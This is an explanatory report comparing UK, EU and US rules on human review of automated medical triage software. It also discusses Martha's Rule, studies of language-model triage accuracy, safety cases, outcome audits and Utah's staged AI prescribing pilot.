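NHS hospitals already run a system for urgent challenges, called Martha's Rule. Patients, families and staff who think a patient is deteriorating and that nobody is listening can phone a dedicated number for a rapid review by a different team. The scheme is named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital, where staff did not act on her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

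People made more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule* gives outcomes for the 16,160 calls up to May. Of these, 4,986 (about 31%) concerned acute deterioration, and 2,965 of those led to a change in treatment, including 664 that involved a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist.

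Hospital staff already use an early warning score, calculated from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when a patient needs urgent review. In the year to May 2026, the score would not have triggered a review in 82% of the deterioration calls. Of the patients in those calls, 14% needed a transfer and another 55% needed some other change in treatment. Families had noticed something the score didn't measure, much as the woman's form might never ask about her jaw.

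These figures don't show how many lives the scheme has saved, because ward staff might have noticed some of the patients an hour later without the calls. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) also cautions against using the data to compare ways of detecting deterioration. But the figures are evidence against a common objection to rapid challenge, that worried people would swamp the service. Hospitals in England admit about 1.5 million patients a month, so even July's record was roughly one call per 900 admissions. Low awareness may be part of the reason, as The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026) reported that only about one in three people knew of the process.

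The scheme has several features that Article 22C lacks. The caller doesn't need to know whether software was involved or why it produced its result. They can call even if a clinician has already done a review, and people who didn't make the first decision then reassess the patient. The NHS Standard Contract also requires trusts to have the scheme's core parts in place by 31 March 2027.

The NHS is now extending it to emergency departments and their waiting rooms, where it could help someone whom a tablet has rated low priority. It plans to finish by March 2028. In a pilot at seven trusts, callers used the number only 69 times in about six months, and Healthcare Today reports that the trusts needed no extra clinical staff. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because it amounts to only about ten calls per trust. None of the announced expansions covers GP practices, so the woman would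 have no number to call.

A GP version would be harder to run, because the reviewing team can't walk over to the patient's bed. A group of practices could share a duty clinician who phones back within, say, 15 minutes. The scheme would still depend on patients being worried, and the woman is not worried.

Another part of Martha's Rule might help her. Hospital staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the answers prompted 448 of the deterioration calls, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment. A practice could text the same questions to every patient two hours after sending them to a pharmacy. If the woman replied "worse", a nurse could ring her at about quarter past ten. That's later than ideal but much earlier than 2 April, and she wouldn't have to suspect that the software was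 wrong.

### Patients who cannot easily object

Some patients would struggle with even a simple button. A patient who speaks little English may not understand the outcome, let alone dispute it. Someone with a learning disability may assume the message is an order. A patient without a smartphone may ask a receptionist to fill in the form and never see the text with the result. The ICO says that information must be clear and accessible, and that organisations should consider people's characteristics and needs when deciding how to take representations. For these patients, that would require a phone number, an interpreter and a person who explains the outcome aloud.

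A form for challenging a triage decision won't help a patient if it has the same options as the original triage form and none of them fits her description of her pain. She needs to be able to describe the pain in her own words to someone who can ask what she means. Hardalupas argues in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* that AI can leave health services stuck in fixed ways of understanding illness and less able to consider how patients describe it.

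Relatives can often object on a patient's behalf. Families and carers made 72% of the Martha's Rule calls up to March 2026, and patients only 14%. Data-protection rights belong to the patient, so a practice may want proof of authority before it discusses a father's triage outcome with his daughter, but data-protection law does not prevent a nurse from writing down what she says and phoning him.

People from the most deprived fifth of areas used the hospital scheme more than one might expect, accounting for 25.8% of deterioration calls but 21.3% of hospital care episodes. Patients in the "other" ethnic group were under-represented, at 2.0% of calls and 2.9% of episodes. About 4% of calls concerned patients whose recorded language was not English, but NHS England has no comparable figure for all inpatients, so it is unclear whether that is low.

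A phone number on a hospital poster is also easier to use than an online process. Patients at home may be alone, with no nurse to ask and no poster to consult. Those who live alone and can't use the app well are probably the most likely to accept a wrong outcome without challenging it, so a practice could make follow-up calls to them first.

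## How do data-protection, AI and United States rules compare?

The same triage software could run in GP practices in Leeds and Munich and in a clinic in Denver. If it sent the woman with the aching jaw to a pharmacy, her rights would depend on which practice or clinic she had contacted, and in Denver she might have almost none. The table compares the rules for the two European practices.

| Question | UK GDPR | EU GDPR | EU AI Act |
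|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules? | Software alone takes a significant decision | The same | The system is high-risk, with or without a human |
| Who carries the duty? | The controller, usually the practice | The same | The provider and the deployer |
| Must a human act before the outcome? | Yes for health data, unless a consent or public-interest condition applies | The same, but legal authority is harder to find | No, but people must be able to override it |
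| Must a human act afterwards? | Yes, if the patient asks | Yes, if the patient asks, though national law may set other safeguards | No right to a review |
| Who gets an explanation? | The patient, about her decision | A patient who asks, about the logic and reasons | The deployer, about the system; under Annex III, also a patient who asks |
| What can she contest? | The decision | The decision, with the same proviso about national law | Nothing directly |
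| Who enforces? | The ICO and the courts | National data-protection authorities and the courts | Mainly market surveillance authorities |
| When do the rules apply? | Since February 2026 | Since May 2018 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

Data-protection law makes the practice answerable to the patient. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the duty covers decisions taken "by or on behalf of" the controller, so the practice can't refer her to the supplier. The AI Act starts with the supplier, which must tell the practice, but not the patient, how the system works and where it is weak. The AI Act and the GDPR complement each other fairly well here, because the practice in Munich would need that information to explain an outcome to her, as the GDPR requires.

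Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation that changes a tool's purpose may also take on the developer's obligations. This could happen to a hospital that buys software for scheduling appointments and then uses it to rank emergency patients.

### Human review as a way out, and as a duty

The main structural difference between the two kinds of law is what happens when a practice adds human review. If the GP spends no time on a request, the software decides alone, so the practice needs a legal condition for using health data and must offer every safeguard. If she spends three minutes on it with the medical record open, her review probably takes the decision outside those rules. No court has decided how much review between those two points is enough.

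Under the AI Act, a high-risk system stays high-risk whether the GP spends three minutes on each request or none. Giving her more time only helps the practice show that it supports her properly.

Under data-protection law, practices can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions if a human meaningfully reviews each one. This gives them a good reason to pay for human review, but also a reason to call a 30-second check meaningful. The AI Act doesn't reward review in this way, so a practice has less to gain by exaggerating what its reviewer does. The Act's weakness is that a practice could arguably comply without anyone reading the woman's answers, as long as trained staff were monitoring the system and able to step in.

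Article 22 protects a person from certain decisions that no human has made, while the AI Act regulates a product that may affect thousands of people. The two are compatible, but complying with one doesn't ensure compliance with the other. Software with a well-designed override that nobody uses might satisfy Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions. If a GP reads every form carefully, the decisions fall outside Article 22, but the provider of a high-risk system still breaches Article 14 if the system gives her no way to move a patient up the queue.

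American rules also differ in how they treat human review. The United States seems to have no federal equivalent of Article 22. The closest rules are a federal ban on discrimination, federal device law, and two state laws whose duties start on 1 January 2027.

### A federal ban on discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. The regulations under it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), apply the ban to "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210).

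The definition covers "any automated or non-automated tool" that supports clinical decisions, so it includes both paper flowcharts and language models. This avoids the European arguments about whether a fixed series of questions counts as a decision or as AI.

Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. TriageGO uses age and sex, so a hospital that uses it has to examine it. The hospital doesn't have to remove those inputs, which can be medically useful. It could instead compare how often the software under-triages men and women who turn out to have had heart attacks.

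The duty to search does not cover every source of bias. Suppose the woman's form never asks for her sex, but the software's developers trained it mainly on heart attacks with chest pain. If women more often have heart attacks without chest pain, the software will miss more of theirs. The general ban on discriminatory use still applies, but because no input measures sex, the hospital has no duty to search for the problem and is less likely to find it.

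A supplier might also argue that fully automatic routing doesn't "support" clinical decision-making, because no clinician decides anything. Accepting that argument would be odd, because patients would lose the protection whenever no clinician was involved. Section 1557's wider ban would still apply to the hospital.

The Office for Civil Rights, part of the federal health department, enforces the rule. It can require a hospital to correct discrimination and can begin proceedings to suspend or end its federal funding. But the rule on decision support tools doesn't require anyone to review a patient's outcome, explain it or tell her that software produced it. If the software missed heart attacks equally often in every group, the woman would have no claim under the rule just because it missed hers.

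### The FDA and the time to think

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with minor corrections on 29 January.

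The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace, and must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must make recommendations to a professional rather than replace or direct her judgment. It must also let her "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Human review can take software outside the FDA's rules, as it can under data-protection law, but the FDA looks at what the software is meant to let doctors do, not at what a particular doctor does. It recommends that the supplier identify the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and point out missing information about the patient. A screen that showed only "low urgency" would be unlikely to meet the FDA's test. One that showed "medical record not checked" would give the GP a reason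 to open the record and find the woman's diabetes.

The FDA doesn't apply this exclusion to urgent decisions. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias. It therefore actively regulates software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, but doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a similar tool that estimates longer-term risk. An algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre is also a device, and software that ranks emergency patients by risk probably would be too.

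This rule deals more directly than any other compared here with the problem of a reviewer who has 30 seconds per patient. But its remedy is to regulate the software as a device, which doesn't give the nurse using it any more time.

It is also unclear which decisions count as "time critical". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without defining the term. Most of the eighty requests in a GP's queue can wait, but the software ranks them partly to find the ones that can't. The FDA's examples suggest that this purpose would make the software time-critical. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a tool that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain, but it would for a tool that chooses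 one for acute back pain after an injury.

Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exclusion, because the third criterion requires a professional user, so the FDA treats it as a device. However, the agency publishes a list of lower-risk software for which it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The list includes symptom questionnaires that recommend "the type of health care facility most appropriate" to the user, much like the form that sent the woman to a pharmacy.

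The same assessment could face the device rules when an emergency nurse sees it and avoid them when no professional does, which seems backwards. The FDA could reply that patients can ignore a recommendation, and that the list describes simple tools. The list doesn't mention software that books an appointment or closes a request, so a product like Smart Triage might not qualify. Covington names patient-facing tools among the subjects the 2026 guidance leaves out.

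### California's rules and their exemptions

California, like the UK, uses the term "significant decision" in its law. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, defines it in the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) as a decision that results in "the provision or denial" of certain services, including health care. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

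These rules, like those in the UK and EU, do not cover decisions with human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The requirement to consider other information is clearer here than in the ICO's draft. A doctor who reread the woman's answers but ignored her record would probably not meet it.

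Without that involvement, a business must tell people what the software will decide, and how, before using it. They can then opt out, and if they opt out before processing starts, the business may not run the software on their information. The business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For triage, the opt-out would be more useful than the appeal because it works before any harm, but the woman would have to distrust the software from the start. If she opted out later, the business could take up to 15 business days to stop.

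The notice must explain how the business uses the software's output, and the regulations suggest that this explanation may cover token review, where a person takes part but doesn't meet the test. A clinic could tell patients, for example, that a doctor glances at each outcome but doesn't open the record. However, a clinic that wrongly believed its checks were adequate wouldn't send the notice. The right to an explanation is weaker than in the EU, because a business can leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a court or regulator.

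Hardly any of this would help a patient in triage. Public hospitals and many non-profit ones are excluded because government bodies and many non-profit organisations don't count as businesses. The underlying privacy act also exempts most medical information. The Vermont Legislature's *California Delete Act Exemptions* (2026) reproduces the 2025 text, which exempts information governed by California's medical confidentiality law or by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Mayer Brown's *Calif. Privacy Law's 3 Limited Exemptions for Health Cos* (2019) says the exemption also covers other patient information that a health-care provider keeps to the same standard.

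California's medical confidentiality law also covers businesses whose apps let people manage medical information. Baker McKenzie's *In the emerging patchwork of US State Consumer Health Privacy laws* explains that the general privacy act doesn't apply where a company is subject to the confidentiality law and complies with it. The symptoms the woman typed into a clinic's form would almost certainly be exempt. So although the definition of a significant decision includes "healthcare services", the information behind most decisions about those services falls outside the act.

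### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's first AI act never took effect. The state passed it in May 2024 and later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

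The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the earlier act's general duty of care but goes further on human review than the GDPR or California's rules. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about access to services such as health care, for example by scoring or ranking people. A doctor's review doesn't remove the patient's rights, because software can still influence the doctor's decision.

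After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The patient can ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and authority, must consider relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The last condition addresses automation bias more directly than the ICO's five criteria. An organisation could test whether it is met by checking how often reviewers change an outcome, though a low rate might only mean that the software is good.

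The act excludes "administrative routing" and "customer service triage", but only for low-stakes decisions that don't materially influence access to a service. Deciding whether a patient with jaw pain sees a doctor is neither low-stakes nor routine, though a supplier might try to rely on these exclusions.

As in California, the health exemptions mean that the act does not cover most patients. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists exemptions for organisations covered by HIPAA, companies that work for those organisations, and medical devices under FDA oversight. The woman's clinic in Denver would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and could include this with its other notices.

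A health-care provider gets the HIPAA exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. If the woman contacted a telehealth company in Texas instead, the company might have to explain the outcome and offer her a review. Two neighbours given the same wrong advice for the same symptoms could have different rights because their doctors work in different states.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and patients can't sue under it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the organisation normally has 60 days to fix it before enforcement action.

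### Automatic routing and a ranked queue

The next table applies all these rules to two versions of the woman's case. In one, the software sends her to a pharmacy and nobody reads her answers. In the other, it places her sixtieth out of eighty and a GP reads her answers properly at four in the afternoon. The entries are inferences, and each assumes she contacts a practice or clinic within that law's territory.

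| Rules | Automatic routing to a pharmacy | Ranked queue read by a GP |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Probably a significant decision; needs a health-data condition and safeguards | The GP's decision is outside the rules; the ranking may not be |
| EU GDPR | The same, but harder to authorise | The same; the SCHUFA case supports treating the ranking as a decision |
| EU AI Act | High-risk if the software is AI and a medical device that needs outside assessment; otherwise unclear | The same; the GP makes no difference |
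| Section 1557 | The hospital or clinic must not discriminate | The same |
| FDA | A device, but perhaps without enforcement | Probably a device under active regulation if it is meant to find emergencies |
| California | A significant decision in principle, but probably exempt | Probably outside the rules even without the exemption |
| Colorado | Covered in principle, but a local clinic is exempt | The same |

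UK and EU law can treat the ranking that made the woman wait as a separate decision, even though the GP reviews her answers properly. California's wording makes this difficult, because delaying a service neither provides nor denies it. Colorado's act expressly mentions ranking, so it would suit this case best if it applied to her clinic.

UK data-protection law and the FDA's policy also treat the two versions in nearly opposite ways. In England, a supplier has a reason to put a clinician between the software and the patient, because the clinician's review can take the decision outside the restriction on health data. In the United States, showing an urgent recommendation to a clinician may bring the software under active regulation, while sending simple advice straight to the patient may avoid it. For legal reasons that have little to do with safety, a supplier selling in both countries could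 end up with more human review in England than in the United States.

### Where the rules leave gaps or collide

The Colorado and FDA exemptions may leave some patients with neither state nor federal protection. Suppose the telehealth company in Texas uses a symptom questionnaire that the FDA regards as a device but doesn't intend to regulate actively. Colorado exempts a device "subject to oversight" by the FDA. If that includes such devices, the woman has no right to a human review under Colorado law, and no federal agency actively regulates the software. If it doesn't, Colorado's law applies. The act doesn't settle which reading is correct, though the attorney general has the power to clarify it.

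Colorado's act requires organisations to keep compliance records for three years, while the EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for logs. Three years matches the usual deadline for a negligence claim in England, but under data-protection law a European hospital would have to show that it needed to keep personal data for that long. Checking for racial bias raises a similar difficulty because it requires data about race, which the UK and EU treat as special category data.

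Suppliers also have reasons to describe the same product differently to regulators and customers. To keep a product outside American device law, a supplier would stress that clinicians can judge each recommendation for themselves. To win a contract, it might promise a busy practice that clinicians will no longer have to triage requests. Both statements could matter in the EU because, according to Osborne Clarke, a system's purpose under the Commission's draft depends on its marketing as well as its instructions. A regulator or a patient's lawyer would therefore benefit from comparing the supplier's marketing with its compliance documents.

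## Could audits and staged release replace review of every case?

Data-protection law gives a practice a good reason to have a person check every triage outcome, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that many of these checks would miss important mistakes. People who accept both points still disagree about what to do.

Defenders of case-by-case review say that only it can help today's patient. A GP who notices the aching jaw can ring the woman this morning, while an audit next month can help only later patients. Review also puts a named clinician behind each outcome. Opponents reply that a 30-second check protects hardly anyone, delays advice for the whole queue and takes doctors' time that sick people need. If the software is at least as accurate as its reviewer, they would rather spend that time finding its faults and fixing them for everybody.

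### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

Green starts from the premise that people can't reliably do what oversight policies ask. They follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and explanations and training don't fix this. American judges, for example, often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, usually for the worse. But much of this evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, and Green also cites a child-welfare tool whose errors staff often caught. In triage, the nurses who most often agreed with TriageGO did better than the software alone. Nurses also have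 information the software lacks, such as the sight of a patient's grey skin, while a judge may have only the file the software used.

Green adds that checking software is harder than doing the original task, because agencies adopt software that predicts better than their staff. This argument applies only partly to triage, because practices often buy triage software to save time, and a GP with the record open may well judge a single case better than software can from a form.

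Green infers from the weakness of oversight that these policies make bad software look acceptable. An agency that trusts a system only if staff regularly overrule it should improve the system or stop using it. This is a strong point against a practice whose GPs overturn a third of pharmacy outcomes. But repairs can take months, and somebody has to protect the patients who use the form in the meantime.

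His last premise is that oversight moves blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A GP with 240 requests to check could be blamed in the same way. But the law can hold both groups responsible. Data-protection law already makes the practice answerable for its decisions, whoever clicked "approve".

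Green wants agencies to show in writing, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that experiments support any human oversight they propose. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He would accept mostly automated decisions where the software is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Triage only partly fits this description. Deciding whether jaw pain and nausea suggest a heart attack requires a prediction, but choosing who gets the last two appointments of the day requires weighing one patient's needs against another's.

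### Is the software as accurate as a clinician?

The largest recent comparison on real patients gives little support for removing clinicians. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 39,375 records from a Greek emergency department. The best raw agreement with the doctors' five-level ratings was 61.7%, and the models tended to over-triage. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek recommended three to five times as many needless admissions as they missed necessary ones, while the reasoning version of ChatGPT-5 missed more necessary admissions than it recommended needless ones.

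The comparison can't show that software beats doctors, because it treated the doctors' ratings as the correct answers. The doctors had also seen the patients, whereas the models had only the notes. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Nedos and colleagues also left out unusable answers, which made up 9.6% of DeepSeek's output and would each leave a patient without an urgency level in a live service.

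Two studies described earlier provide enough data to separate under-triage from over-triage in real patients. The Finnish checker Omaolo rated 17% of 877 patients less urgently than a nurse did and, by subtraction, about 29% more urgently. On the American phone line, doctors raised 10% of the ratings that nurses queried and lowered 34%. Both systems over-triaged more often than they under-triaged, but they still under-triaged many patients.

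Models tend to score better on written cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time. But 25 of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency assessment, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% without under-triaging anyone. In a GP inbox where one request in twenty is urgent, the same program would score 5%. The models were weakest at separating patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home, which is much of what a GP practice would want them to do.

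Clinicians are not a perfect standard either. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports that even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients. It also reports that agreement between language models and human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899 in earlier studies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular product, on patients like its own.

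Evidence on diagnosis is more favourable to software. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored well above the doctors on complex written cases.

A system that diagnoses so well could probably become good at triage too. But GPT-4 worked from prepared cases, while the woman's triage form has to decide where to send her from whatever answers she gives. An error in diagnosis is also different from an error in triage. Software that mistakes one heart condition for another may still correctly send an ambulance. Software that names the most likely cause of nausea will usually be right, but will sometimes send someone having a heart attack to a pharmacy.

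### Safety cases and audits

The NHS already requires some oversight of whole systems. The standard DCB0129 requires developers to assess clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that adopt their products. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls this guidance legally required. A developer must keep clinical safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The adopter must check the developer's compliance, then consider how its own staff will use the product.

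The central document is usually a safety case, an argument, supported by evidence and a log of hazards, that the product is safe enough for its intended use. For the woman's form, one hazard would be a heart attack without chest pain, and the developer could reduce the risk by asking every patient with nausea about jaw and arm pain. That would protect her better than a hurried reviewer. A developer could instead write only "a clinician reviews the outcome" beside the hazard. Green would want evidence that the clinician catches such cases, which a test with planted errors could provide.

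NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

A safety case contains predictions, so somebody has to test them against what happens to patients. An outcome audit could link triage decisions to hospital records and count how many people sent to a pharmacy were admitted within three days. This would find the woman's case even if every reviewer had agreed with the software. It would miss a patient who died at home unless the audit included death records, and it would count some patients who became ill only after triage.

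The auditors also need separate results for different groups of patients. Suppose software misses 5% of 900 heart attacks with chest pain and 40% of 100 without it. It would miss 85 of the 1,000, or 8.5%, and so pass a 10% limit, even though it fails two in five patients like the woman.

Audits of rare mistakes also work best when a supplier or the NHS pools results from many practices. If, as before, the software wrongly sends about one emergency per practice to a pharmacy each month, a random 10% audit at a single practice would include one roughly every ten months, too seldom for the practice to notice a pattern. Across 200 practices, the same audit would include about 20 a month. Even then, the audit would miss the other 180 patients, and the auditors would reach the 20 too late to help them.

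### Utah's staged release

Utah is testing a move from individual review to audits. The state can temporarily relax particular rules for one company's product, and in autumn 2026 it let Nolla Health's AI issue initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors.

For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. The AI then prescribes by itself, and a doctor checks its decisions afterwards. These checks are daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). This stage ends at the 500th patient in some accounts, but in others, including KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, it covers about 500 patients after the first 100. After that, doctors check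 a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter oversight, in which two independent doctors approve every prescription at first. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require it to hand the case to a person. Later audits cover at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event pauses automatic prescribing and brings back full review.

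If a health service copied this approach for triage, the hard stops would matter more than the agreement rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are urgent. Software that marked every request non-urgent would agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time and miss all 50. A better test would count misses among urgent patients only. As a rule of thumb, 300 urgent cases without a miss give 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. If one request in twenty is urgent, finding 300 urgent cases takes about 6,000 requests, or 25 working days at a practice that receives 240 a day. But the reviewers could overlook some of the same cases as the software, so the test should use hospital outcomes too.

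An earlier Utah pilot shows how much the first stage can matter politically. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state stressed in reply that doctors still reviewed every recommendation, TechTarget reports. That was a fair answer at the time, but the later stages are designed to remove that review. The early results were encouraging, but they came from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has begun an independent review.

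Utah keeps a doctor answerable at every stage, because each prescription goes out under a licensed doctor's name. In the later stages, that doctor may be responsible for a prescription they never saw, which is a little like the transfer of blame that worries Green. The company must also carry insurance or set money aside for claims.

The pilot is a weak precedent for urgent care, where a missed heart attack can be fatal. Acne is rarely dangerous, and a patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it. Utah has kept emergency and acute care out of its pilots, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test AI where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. A GP practice that had given its reviewers other work would also find it difficult to return to full review, so it would need spare staff or a plan to move patients to the phone.

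### Would this satisfy present law?

In the UK, a triage system's legal position would change during a staged release. While doctors properly reviewed the first 100 patients, their involvement could be meaningful. From the 101st patient, they would review cases only after the outcome took effect, and later sampling would leave most cases unread. Under the ICO's draft guidance, spot checks are not meaningful involvement, so significant decisions would become solely automated. The patient's safeguards and the restriction on health data would then apply.

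Good audit results would support an argument that automation is proportionate and benefits the public, but they couldn't supply the legal authority for it. In the EU, a member state could include staged release among the patient safeguards in a law authorising automated triage. Article 14 of the AI Act is easier to reconcile with reviewing a sample of cases, because it doesn't expressly require anyone to read every one.

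### Reviewing only some cases

A practice can have a person review the cases where they are most likely to prevent harm, as a middle option between reviewing every case and reviewing a sample. The table compares five ways to choose these cases.

| Cases a person reviews | What this could catch | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Every downgrade, meaning an outcome that sends the patient elsewhere or makes her wait | The woman's pharmacy outcome | A patient who gets a same-day appointment but needs an ambulance |
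| Cases in which the software has low confidence | Borderline and unusual symptoms | Confident mistakes, probably including the woman's |
| Cases in which a second system disagrees | Mistakes that only one system makes | Mistakes that both make |
| A random sample, rated before the reviewer sees the software's answer | The error rate for every kind of outcome | Nearly all individual patients |
| Patients who later report feeling worse | Deterioration after a wrong outcome | Patients who don't reply, and harm before they do |

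Mandatory review of downgrades looks like the most promising way to reduce under-triage. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the software missed five urgent patients, and a reviewer who read everything reduced that only to 4.8. Suppose 400 of the outcomes are downgrades and include four of the five misses. If the reviewer reads only those and may raise urgency but not lower it, the same 40% catch rate corrects 1.6 misses and adds no new ones. The total falls to 3.4, and each reviewed case gets two and a half times as much of the reviewer's attention.

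These numbers are invented, and the benefit would shrink if more of the misses were among the 600 unread requests. The practice could check for this by reading a random sample of those requests. It could also slip known emergencies into the reviewer's list to see whether she still notices them after a quiet month.

Under UK law, the 600 unread outcomes in this design would count as having no human involvement. Many would be repeat prescriptions or prompt appointments, which probably aren't significant decisions. The decision to give a four o'clock appointment to the patient who needed an ambulance would be an exception. The practice couldn't identify her in advance, so it would still need a legal condition for using her health data.
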